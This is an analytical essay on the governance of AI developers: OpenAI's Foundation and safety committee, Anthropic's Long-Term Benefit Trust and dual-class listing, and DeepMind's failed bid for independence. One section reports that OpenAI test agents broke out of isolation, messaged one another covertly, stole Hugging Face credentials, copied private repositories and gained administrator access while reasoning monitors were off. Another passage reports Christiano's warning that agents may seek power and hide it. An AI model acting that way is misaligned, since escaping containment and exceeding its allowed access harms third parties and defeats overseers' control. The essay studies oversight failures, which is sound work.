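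Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The argument is that the nonprofit sold its claim on the company's earnings in a future where AGI succeeds and those earnings reach trillions of dollars. Outsiders can't check this properly because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant, though Jennings hired an independent financial adviser to examine the deal.

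The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. But a delay of a few weeks would hardly affect whether the company reaches a 15-year target, and a disaster could easily make it miss. The warrant is more worrying if the committee is considering a halt of several years.

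### Two formal delays

The best evidence of the committee's work comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns the rival developer xAI, over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. A jury rejected the $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate suit in which xAI had accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's verdict left the new structure in place, but the case was about how OpenAI had adopted it and did not settle whether the Foundation now supervises the company well.

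Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the trial on 12 May. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying the committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for information before its final review, and waiting for the answers also delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

This sworn, first-hand testimony comes closer to meeting the five conditions than anything else known about OpenAI's board. The committee had the power to delay the models, chose to use it and got the delay. Management had presumably planned to release the models sooner, or the committee would not have had to ask. The requests for information may matter even more, because they let a committee slow a launch without accusing anyone of recklessness.

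But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, when, for how long, or what the committee was worried about. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the delays may have happened before it too. Kolter's description would fit a two-day wait for a missing test result or a two-month delay over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

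### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated systems where the company was testing them and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were running as agents, so they could take actions on computers by themselves. OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's reports, news coverage and a conference talk.

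| Date in 2026 | Events | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents meant to be isolated from one another begin exchanging messages | One team notices in May but does not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity continues | Staff link it to a particular test but advise that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents crash an internal server | Staff repair it, which happens to wipe the agents' messages, and resume testing |
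| A weekend in July | Around 700 agents take part in the attack on Hugging Face | The monitors that read models' reasoning are not running on these tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the break-in | OpenAI realises only after this that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents took more than 17,000 actions during the attack. They stole some of Hugging Face's internal credentials, copied several private code repositories, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the tests before the attack. They knew something was wrong, and on two of those occasions they decided to continue.

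What the directors knew is not public. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee will oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of them, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's.

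It seems more likely that the committee didn't know than that it knew and let the tests go on, because the staff closest to the agents didn't grasp what they were seeing. If so, OpenAI's arrangements for informing the committee failed in the kind of situation they exist for. Part-time directors will rarely spot a danger that full-time engineers have missed, but they can insist on rules made in advance, such as requiring monitors for every test of a model's hacking ability. There is no sign that this committee did so.

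Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, after errors in setting up their tests, so the break-in doesn't show that OpenAI's structure is worse than its rivals'. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious because so many agents worked together and the company had seen early signs. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research carried out a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, but not of the board's.

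The fullest answers may come from governments. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

### The August slowdown

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a new model it was preparing, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

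On 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing training. It had paused many jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, and it promised new safeguards and a revised framework. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was the first of its models to reach the critical level, and it released the model within days.

OpenAI paused valuable work for security reasons, which critics often claim no company will do, but nothing public connects the pause to the board. Management had plenty of reasons to slow down without prompting from directors. The Preparedness Framework, which management applies, already called for a halt to further development at the critical level, and the company had just been through an embarrassing break-in. Directors may have prompted the pause anyway, but OpenAI has not said so.

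The release reveals more about the committee than the pause does. Сизов reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, so it presumably approved this one. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before OpenAI had one, but OpenAI had not yet updated it when it announced that Astra had reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was improvising its protections, which included isolated testing, extra monitoring and tighter limits on network access. These protections may have been good, but a committee that wanted the framework to bind management could have held Astra back until the new version was ready.

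In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower safety document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation of it. The framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models in use inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were inside the company, so the framework that carries legal penalties largely excludes that kind of use.

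*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September Altman told the Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. He also called for global standards. This was again a promise by the chief executive, and it is hard to hold OpenAI to it because nobody outside the company knows how fast it had planned to go.

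### What critics say about the first year

Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements point by point in September 2026 and found no clear breach. It marked most commitments as met or presumed met, often because there was no public information either way. It questioned whether anyone uses the powers the states secured. *OpenAI Report Card* similarly judged that the nonprofit's control met the minimum requirements but not the intent. The groups behind both reviews have campaigned against OpenAI for some time, but on these points they rely largely on documents and testimony that others can check.

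Critics mainly object to the overlapping boards, because the Foundation directors who are supposed to replace failing directors on the commercial board would mostly be replacing themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business moving together. This defence has some merit, since the directors of 2023 knew too little about the company they supervised, and a director who attends the commercial board's meetings at least hears what management reports to it. But Kolter gets the same information as an observer, without owing any duty to the shareholders. The Foundation could make several more of its directors observers instead of members of the commercial board and lose very little.

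The critics have also found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. When a lawyer at the trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". His answer was accurate about research, but it was an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

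This criticism seems the strongest, because the problem would be easy to fix. The Foundation decides what staff it reasonably needs, and the company has to provide them free of charge. A committee with ten engineers of its own could have read the incident reports in June. If the committee has no engineers, that is most likely because the Foundation's board never asked for any.

Business ties are another concern. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors at the time had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Besides the holdings disclosed in court, David Vélez's Nubank and Robin Vince's BNY are both customers large enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot service that buys heavily from OpenAI, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund. These ties are not equally serious. A month's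 delay to OpenAI's next model would barely affect BNY, whereas a data centre investor benefits more the faster AI companies expand. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation that includes Altman's business dealings.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company defines "safety and security", although both the mission-only duty and the committee's approval right depend on that definition. Not For Private Gain asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon. The definition would also matter if executives wanted to move computing power from safety research to a new product. If the move is classed as a safety decision, directors must ignore the profits and the committee can block it, but if it is classed as a budget decision, directors can weigh the profits and the committee may never hear of it. Management will usually classify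 the decision, since it chooses what the directors see. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the relevant lines of the contract.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and the safety committee, its most substantial answer to its critics. The appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director and gave the committee a member who thinks the company is running an unacceptable risk.

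Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, and that each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers to make further improvements. Within six months, algorithms could advance more than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. Christiano thought recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical worry, and put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

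Christiano joined believing that OpenAI could considerably reduce the danger if it "rises to the occasion", and was encouraged that other directors and the company's leaders took the issue seriously. Christiano added that the appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee does badly by that standard because outsiders can verify almost nothing about it.

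By mid-November, Christiano's estimate of the risk of AI takeover in the coming year had risen to about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Christiano now argued that developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now" because their security was too weak to prevent theft. "Extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If developers later slowed down for safety, someone who had stolen their methods could race ahead. Fixing the security would take months, possibly up to a year. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and admitted that few people share this view.

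On this evidence, Christiano has continued to speak out since joining OpenAI's board, although critics had feared that a safety researcher would go quiet there. The statement also gives outsiders a rare look at what one director wants. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI has adopted such a pause. Christiano may not have persuaded the rest of the committee, or the committee may lack the power to stop algorithm research as opposed to a release. Christiano has also been in the post for only three months, so it may be too soon to expect a change.

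OpenAI has made other changes since the break-in. In September, it disclosed several further incidents and set up a process for reporting them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site to check its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If they report to the committee as well as to management, they could supply much of the expertise that part-time directors lack. However, OpenAI invited them, and the agreements with the states don't oblige it to keep them.

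### The missing annual report

The annual report was meant to let the public judge whether OpenAI was keeping to its mission. Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon after the restructuring's anniversary in late October 2026, and asked for it to cover when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had, and what the company had told it before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI does not appear to have published a report by early December.

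OpenAI Group may not have broken the agreement. It has to report "at least annually", but the clause sets no date for the first report and requires it to cover only progress towards the mission. A promotional document about medical research and free ChatGPT accounts might be enough. Bonta's office can ask harder questions in its regular meetings with the company, but nobody has disclosed what happens in them.

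### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the right to appoint directors comes with the Class N shares, regardless of the size of the Foundation's ordinary stake. The danger is the renegotiation that usually comes before a listing, when banks and large investors ask for simpler terms. Weakening the Class N rights would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to the states. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive.

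If OpenAI Group went public, it would probably count as a controlled company, because one holder chooses all its directors, but its agreement with California would still require a majority of them to be independent. More investors would be able to sue over how directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public benefit purpose. They would have a hard time suing over a model delayed for safety, since the charter requires directors to disregard those financial interests on safety questions. OpenAI's directors would therefore have better legal protection when delaying a model for safety than directors of an ordinary listed company.

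Outsiders would learn more about OpenAI if it listed its shares, because it would have to describe its governance and main risks in securities filings, and investors can sue over false statements in those filings. The contract that gives the committee its powers might also become public.

It would also make the financial cost of restraint visible every day. At the March valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $19 billion on paper. OpenAI said that month that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion in its charitable programmes over the following year. If directors held back a major model, the Foundation could lose the equivalent of many years of grants in an afternoon, and nine of the eleven directors would also have to explain the fall to OpenAI Group's shareholders.

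## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. When the offering closed the next day, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. Those shares give them almost no say in who runs the company, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks most of the directors and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the vote on the others.

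### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to give directors a reason to weigh the public's interests against investors' when the company's decisions would affect people far outside it. Anthropic explained at the time that when it closed a funding round that year, it created a new class of shares, Class T, and gave them all to the trust. The trust has seats for five trustees, who own no stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

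Class T shares pay nothing, but they let the trustees elect and remove certain directors. According to a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article by Anthropic's legal advisers, the trustees would at first elect one of the board's five directors, then two, and finally a majority of three. Each step would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a certain amount of money. The company's investors and founders therefore kept control of the board while the trust was new.

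The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. According to loops, who has studied the charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

Accounts differ on what the trustees can do after they get such a notice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. loops thinks the notice is meant to let the trustees act through the directors they chose. The second reading fits Anthropic's prospectus better. Popular AI points out that the company told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

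The trustees' power is therefore indirect. Suppose they learn that Anthropic plans to give its best model to a business partner in two weeks, and they think this is dangerous. They can advise against it. If the directors they chose won't intervene, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can vote to stop the transfer. This would all have to happen within the two weeks, and the new directors would be voting on a technical question within days of joining. Threatening to replace the directors might work faster, but only if they believe the trustees would do it.

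### The long wait for a majority

The trustees were slow to use their main power, the right to elect directors. In spring 2024 they could elect one, and their first choice, Jay Kreps, joined the board that year. They were due to gain a second seat in July 2024 and a third, which would give them a majority, in November. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority about 17 months later, on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined what was by then a seven-seat board.

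The trustees had no deadline, and these dates marked only the first day on which they could act. Taking a few months to find the right person would have been reasonable, but 17 months is harder to justify at a company whose founders were warning that AI might soon become very dangerous.

The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps left on 22 May, and the trustees had still not filled his seat in late October. They had a majority for less than six weeks in the two years after they were due to gain the right to one.

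None of this required investors to object, at least in public. The trustees may have been busy or too choosy. But loops found that the charter refers to a separate "Voting Agreement", which the trust has joined and which was not public in early October. It may restrict whom the trustees can appoint. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees were slow to act or were held back by an agreement with the company and its investors.

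### Five classes of share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new arrangement appeared the next month in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus.

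| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share; together no more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Full | No end date; cannot convert into another class |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few specified matters | None | The prospectus's cover gives no end date |
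| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose | None | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally converts to Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
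| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board's authorised members | None | No expiry date |

Anthropic had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), but its final prospectus in November offered 980 million at $83. The banks later exercised their option to buy another 147 million. Selling more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' voting control, because Class F carries 50.1% of the vote however many other shares exist.

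Class N shares, by contrast, give Amazon and Google a financial interest in Anthropic's success but no vote on its directors. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation has both a large stake in OpenAI and the right to choose its directors, whereas Anthropic has given the stake to a fund and the right to choose directors to a trust. The trustees therefore don't have to worry that delaying a model will shrink an endowment they manage.

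### What the founders control

Besides the two Amodeis, the founders are Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares before the listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so Anthropic had roughly 17 billion shares in all. The founders' combined stake was therefore

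(7 × 240 million) ÷ 17 billion = about 10%.

They have a tenth of the company's economic value and, through Class F shares, just over half of the general vote. They can also vote their own Class A shares, which adds about five percentage points to their share of the vote.

The founders will keep this control even if they give away most of their stake. Each has pledged to donate 80% of it, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give up 98% and still have a say in how Class F votes. The remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million at the offer price. Giving away so much might make it easier for the founders to accept a costly delay. But it also leaves people with a small and shrinking share of the profits voting on behalf of everyone else, which is investors' usual worry about unequal voting rights.

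The founders hold Class F as a group, and a majority of them decides how it votes. Ordinary shareholders can decide an election only if the founders can't form a majority, in which case the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a board candidate and Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour, Class F also splits 60 to 40 and the candidate wins.

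The number of founders needed for a majority falls as founders leave, from four when there are seven to two when there are three. Two founders could therefore one day direct 50.1% of the company's vote. Class F disappears only after the number of founders has stayed below three for 90 days.

Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but they could not replace them all at once. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once used staggered terms to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since abandoned them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic plans to adopt them for that reason or a similar one.

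The trust would become more important at that point. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust can't set strategy, so "run" is a little strong, but nobody else would have a bloc of votes comparable to the founders'. Anthropic has also planned for Class T passing to someone who does not share its mission. In that case, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though those are hard to enforce.

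### When a seat is empty

Under the pre-listing charter, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. An empty seat can therefore matter as much as a bad appointment.

Suppose the board votes on whether to delay a new model by three months for extra testing. The trust's three appointees vote for the delay, and the directors elected by stockholders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, vote against it.

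| | For the delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust seats filled, with the fourth director also in favour | 4 | 3 | The delay goes ahead |
| One trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive breaks the tie, and the model can be released |

Dario Amodei would in effect have two votes, one as a director and a casting vote as chief executive. The trust's directors could overrule management only if the empty seat were filled. Amodei probably could not use the casting vote to save his own job, since he would have an obvious conflict of interest.

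The directors might not split this way. Razavi might side with the directors chosen by the trust, and one of those directors might side with management. The Amodeis might want the delay themselves, but a majority is useful mainly when directors disagree.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, describes the mechanism, which applies only to the "designated" director, one of the trust's four seats. When the trustees choose this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

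This affects the balance of the whole board. The founders can fill three seats through Class F, and the trustees can fill three without anyone's approval. The designated director has the seventh seat and so the deciding vote whenever the two groups disagree. The trust elects a majority of the board, but the trustees may need the employees' consent to fill the seat that makes it a majority.

If the trustees thought the designated director had become too deferential to management, they could remove the director and nominate an AI safety researcher. If the nominating committee objected, the employees would decide whether the researcher joined the board. If the employees backed the committee, the trustees would have failed to change the balance of the board even though they all agreed on the change.

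OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to overrule their directors in 2023, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on one seat. That seems an improvement, because a ballot lets people support the trustees without signing a public letter in front of their colleagues. But it also gives a say to thousands of people who own shares in the company and whose managers may have strong views on how they should vote. Nobody knows how they would vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its mission, so their votes could help the board restrain the company, which employees' votes rarely do.

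Getting rid of the trust would be harder. Under the pre-listing charter, Class T could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and the support of large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops infers that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust described such a "failsafe", which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic gave no percentages.

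The listing changed what any such percentage would mean. If Class F's votes count towards the total, the share of the remaining votes that the founders would need is

(required majority − 50.1) ÷ 49.9.

The figures below are illustrations. None of the thresholds comes from Anthropic.

| If the required majority were | The founders would need this share of the Class A votes |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
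| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders' Class A shares would carry roughly a tenth of the Class A votes, and employees' shares would add some more. The founders and staff might need little support from outside investors to reach a two-thirds threshold, but they would need a great deal to reach 85%.

The same arithmetic protects the trust from investors. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote, so no one can reach a supermajority without them, and a hedge fund that wanted to abolish the trust would first have to persuade most of them. If Class F does not count, neither result holds. Outside shareholders would then have much more influence, and the founders' control would protect the trust less.

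The charter and the prospectus are public. As of 7 October, the trust agreement, the Voting Agreement and a separate agreement on investors' rights were not, though loops thought Anthropic might publish some of them as part of the listing. The trust agreement matters most, because it is hard to judge how independent the trustees are without knowing exactly who can dismiss them or take away their powers. Anthropic asks the public to trust this structure, and it should not have waited for a stock sale to explain it.

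### What the trustees are known to have done

The trustees' three appointments to the current board are the clearest evidence that they have influenced Anthropic. When Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026, Anthropic said the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. This advice could matter a lot, but it leaves little evidence, and Anthropic does not have to disclose what the trustees recommended or whether anyone listened.

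The Financial Times made the most specific claim, reporting that the trustees had encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of one of its models. It didn't attribute the claim, so readers can't judge whether it came from a trustee, an executive or someone else who wanted the trust to look effective. If the claim is true, the trustees knew about the model early enough to advise on its release, whereas OpenAI's directors didn't know about ChatGPT before it was released in 2022.

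This evidence still falls well short of showing that the trustees constrained the company. "Encouraged" could describe a hard argument that changed the executives' minds, or a polite meeting in which the trustees praised a plan management had already made. A limited release can also suit a company commercially, for example when it is short of computing power. The missing evidence is a record of what the executives intended before they heard from the trustees. The evidence about OpenAI is better on this point, because Kolter said under oath that his committee twice asked for a delay.

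Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026 doesn't show whether the directors or trustees constrain the company either. Dario Amodei announced it as a company decision, and they may have asked for it or simply agreed to it.

The advance notices could provide better evidence. The trustees could publish a short annual statement of how many notices they received, how often they objected and whether the company changed its plans, without the technical details. One year with no objections would not prove that the trustees had been idle, but several in a row, during very fast AI progress, would be hard to explain.

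### Objections from people who want a stronger trust

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, and critics doubt that people chosen by the founders will stand up to them. Only Shah remains from that group, but trustees choose their own successors, and members of a self-selecting body tend to choose people like themselves. The founders' influence has probably weakened with each change of trustee, though it's impossible to say by how much.

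Critics also object that the trust has no AI safety researcher. Anthropic's best defence is that trustees mainly need to be good judges of people, because the directors make the decisions. If so, the directors need the expertise, but the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom has specialist knowledge of AI.

Critics have proposed that the trust hire its own staff, which would be fairly cheap. In one version, the trustees would employ a technical expert inside Anthropic who owned no shares and whom the company could not fire. That person could read test results before managers summarised them. The proposal would not require replacing trustees or directors, and it addresses the lack of information that OpenAI's safety committee seems to have faced before the Hugging Face break-in.

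Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She already helps decide how Class F votes as a member of the founders' group, and her committee seat lets her help send the trustees' choice of designated director to the employees. The founders therefore have some influence over all but three of the board's seats.

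Anthropic created the trust to oversee its managers, so it is hard to defend putting its president on the committee that can challenge the trust's appointments. The case for including her is that she knows which skills the board lacks, the committee can't install its own candidate in the designated seat, and the outside directors can organise around Hastings, the lead independent director. But the committee could get her opinion without giving her a vote.

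The most important gap may be the lack of a clear rule on who decides whether to release a dangerous model. No public document clearly gives the final decision to Anthropic's board or its safety and risk committee. According to Popular AI, the trustees and founders elect directors, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy Claude, the company's AI model. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, since its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a release.

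Anthropic's directors could at any time require management to get their approval before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. Without such a rule, the board decides on a release only if someone brings the decision to it. An executive who is confident that a model is safe has no obvious reason to do that, and overconfident executives are one of the main dangers a board is supposed to guard against.

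### The opposite objection, and the case for insulation

Fried's worry about guardians with too much power also applies to Anthropic's trustees, since they have no money at stake and don't answer to investors. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's "could do whatever they wanted".

But Anthropic's trust is a weaker guardian than the Ben & Jerry's board was. The trustees can't overrule a business decision, employees may have a vote on one of the trustees' directors, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust. Removing these checks would strengthen the trust but bring back some of Fried's problem. Publishing the rules and filling the empty seat would make the trust more effective without making the trustees any harder to remove.

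Anthropic argues that the company should be free from investor pressure, and on this view the structure is meant to leave ordinary shareholders with little power. It wrote in the prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. It also warned investors that Class A holders generally can't affect the result of any vote.

That argument is fairly strong for the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales described. A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would have at most 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors, so the board does not need to drop a costly safety measure to keep a bidder away.

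Investors have also become used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The companies with unequal votes may simply have been better businesses, since founders with a very attractive company can demand more control. The data suggest that a company can deny investors control and still raise plenty of money, but they don't show whether it will spend the money cautiously.

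Votes are also only one way to put pressure on a company. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before the listing and had committed itself to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing power. The new shares it sold brought in up to $92 billion before fees. Even together, these sums cover little more than a quarter of the commitments:

(131 + 92) ÷ 800 = 28%.

The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. A long delay to a major model would reduce revenue while Anthropic still had bills to pay. Shareholders who can't vote can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares. Kahn expected the listing to put more pressure on the governance structure, and this is the most likely way that would happen.

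Insulation from investors also does not restrain the founders. The structure protects them from shareholders who would rather sell a model the founders want to delay, and from shareholders who might object if the founders go faster than is safe. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, at a company that expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so and does not intend to slow down much on its own. The founders have chosen that plan while holding 50.1% of the vote. The trustees could restrain them only by electing directors who are willing to disagree with them, and they might also need the staff's support to fill the designated seat.

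## Developers controlled by a founder or a parent company: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and the two founders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, together hold most of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. The directors of these companies have the usual legal authority over the business, but they keep their seats only as long as the founders want them there. None of the three developers has a nonprofit like OpenAI's or a trust like Anthropic's, which elects most of Anthropic's directors even though the company's founders hold just over half of the general vote.

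### DeepMind's search for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. As part of the sale, Google promised an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. DeepMind later declined to say who sat on it.

Hassabis hoped to make powerful AI safer by gathering the best developers in a single team, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, attended by guests including Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both later backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them to "double-cross him". Outsiders who know the field well enough to oversee an AI laboratory may also want to compete with it.

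DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups among their proposals. The leaders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were researching, according to The Verge Today, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story by Parmy Olson. Google replied that nonprofit status made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. It ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

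DeepMind's leaders had little to bargain with, and their main threat was to leave. They had already sold the company to Google and needed it to cover DeepMind's large losses. Google had no reason to give up control, whereas investors in OpenAI and Anthropic had to accept those companies' structures if they wanted to invest.

Mission structures usually exist so that directors can restrain managers, but at DeepMind the managers wanted the restraint and Google, the owner, refused it. It's hard to say how much difference independence would have made, since DeepMind would still have needed enormous computing power, and Google was the obvious supplier. A supplier with that much leverage can influence a laboratory without owning it, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in 2023.

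In April 2023, as it tried to catch up with ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he stepped aside to become Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

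Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation in which Google is to invest. Google seems more willing to accept a stated mission at a company it partly owns than at the laboratory its products depend on. Public benefit corporation status would also bind directors much less than the nonprofit structure DeepMind had asked for.

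### Google's nine-day ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google also announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members would meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions about AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, decided not to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

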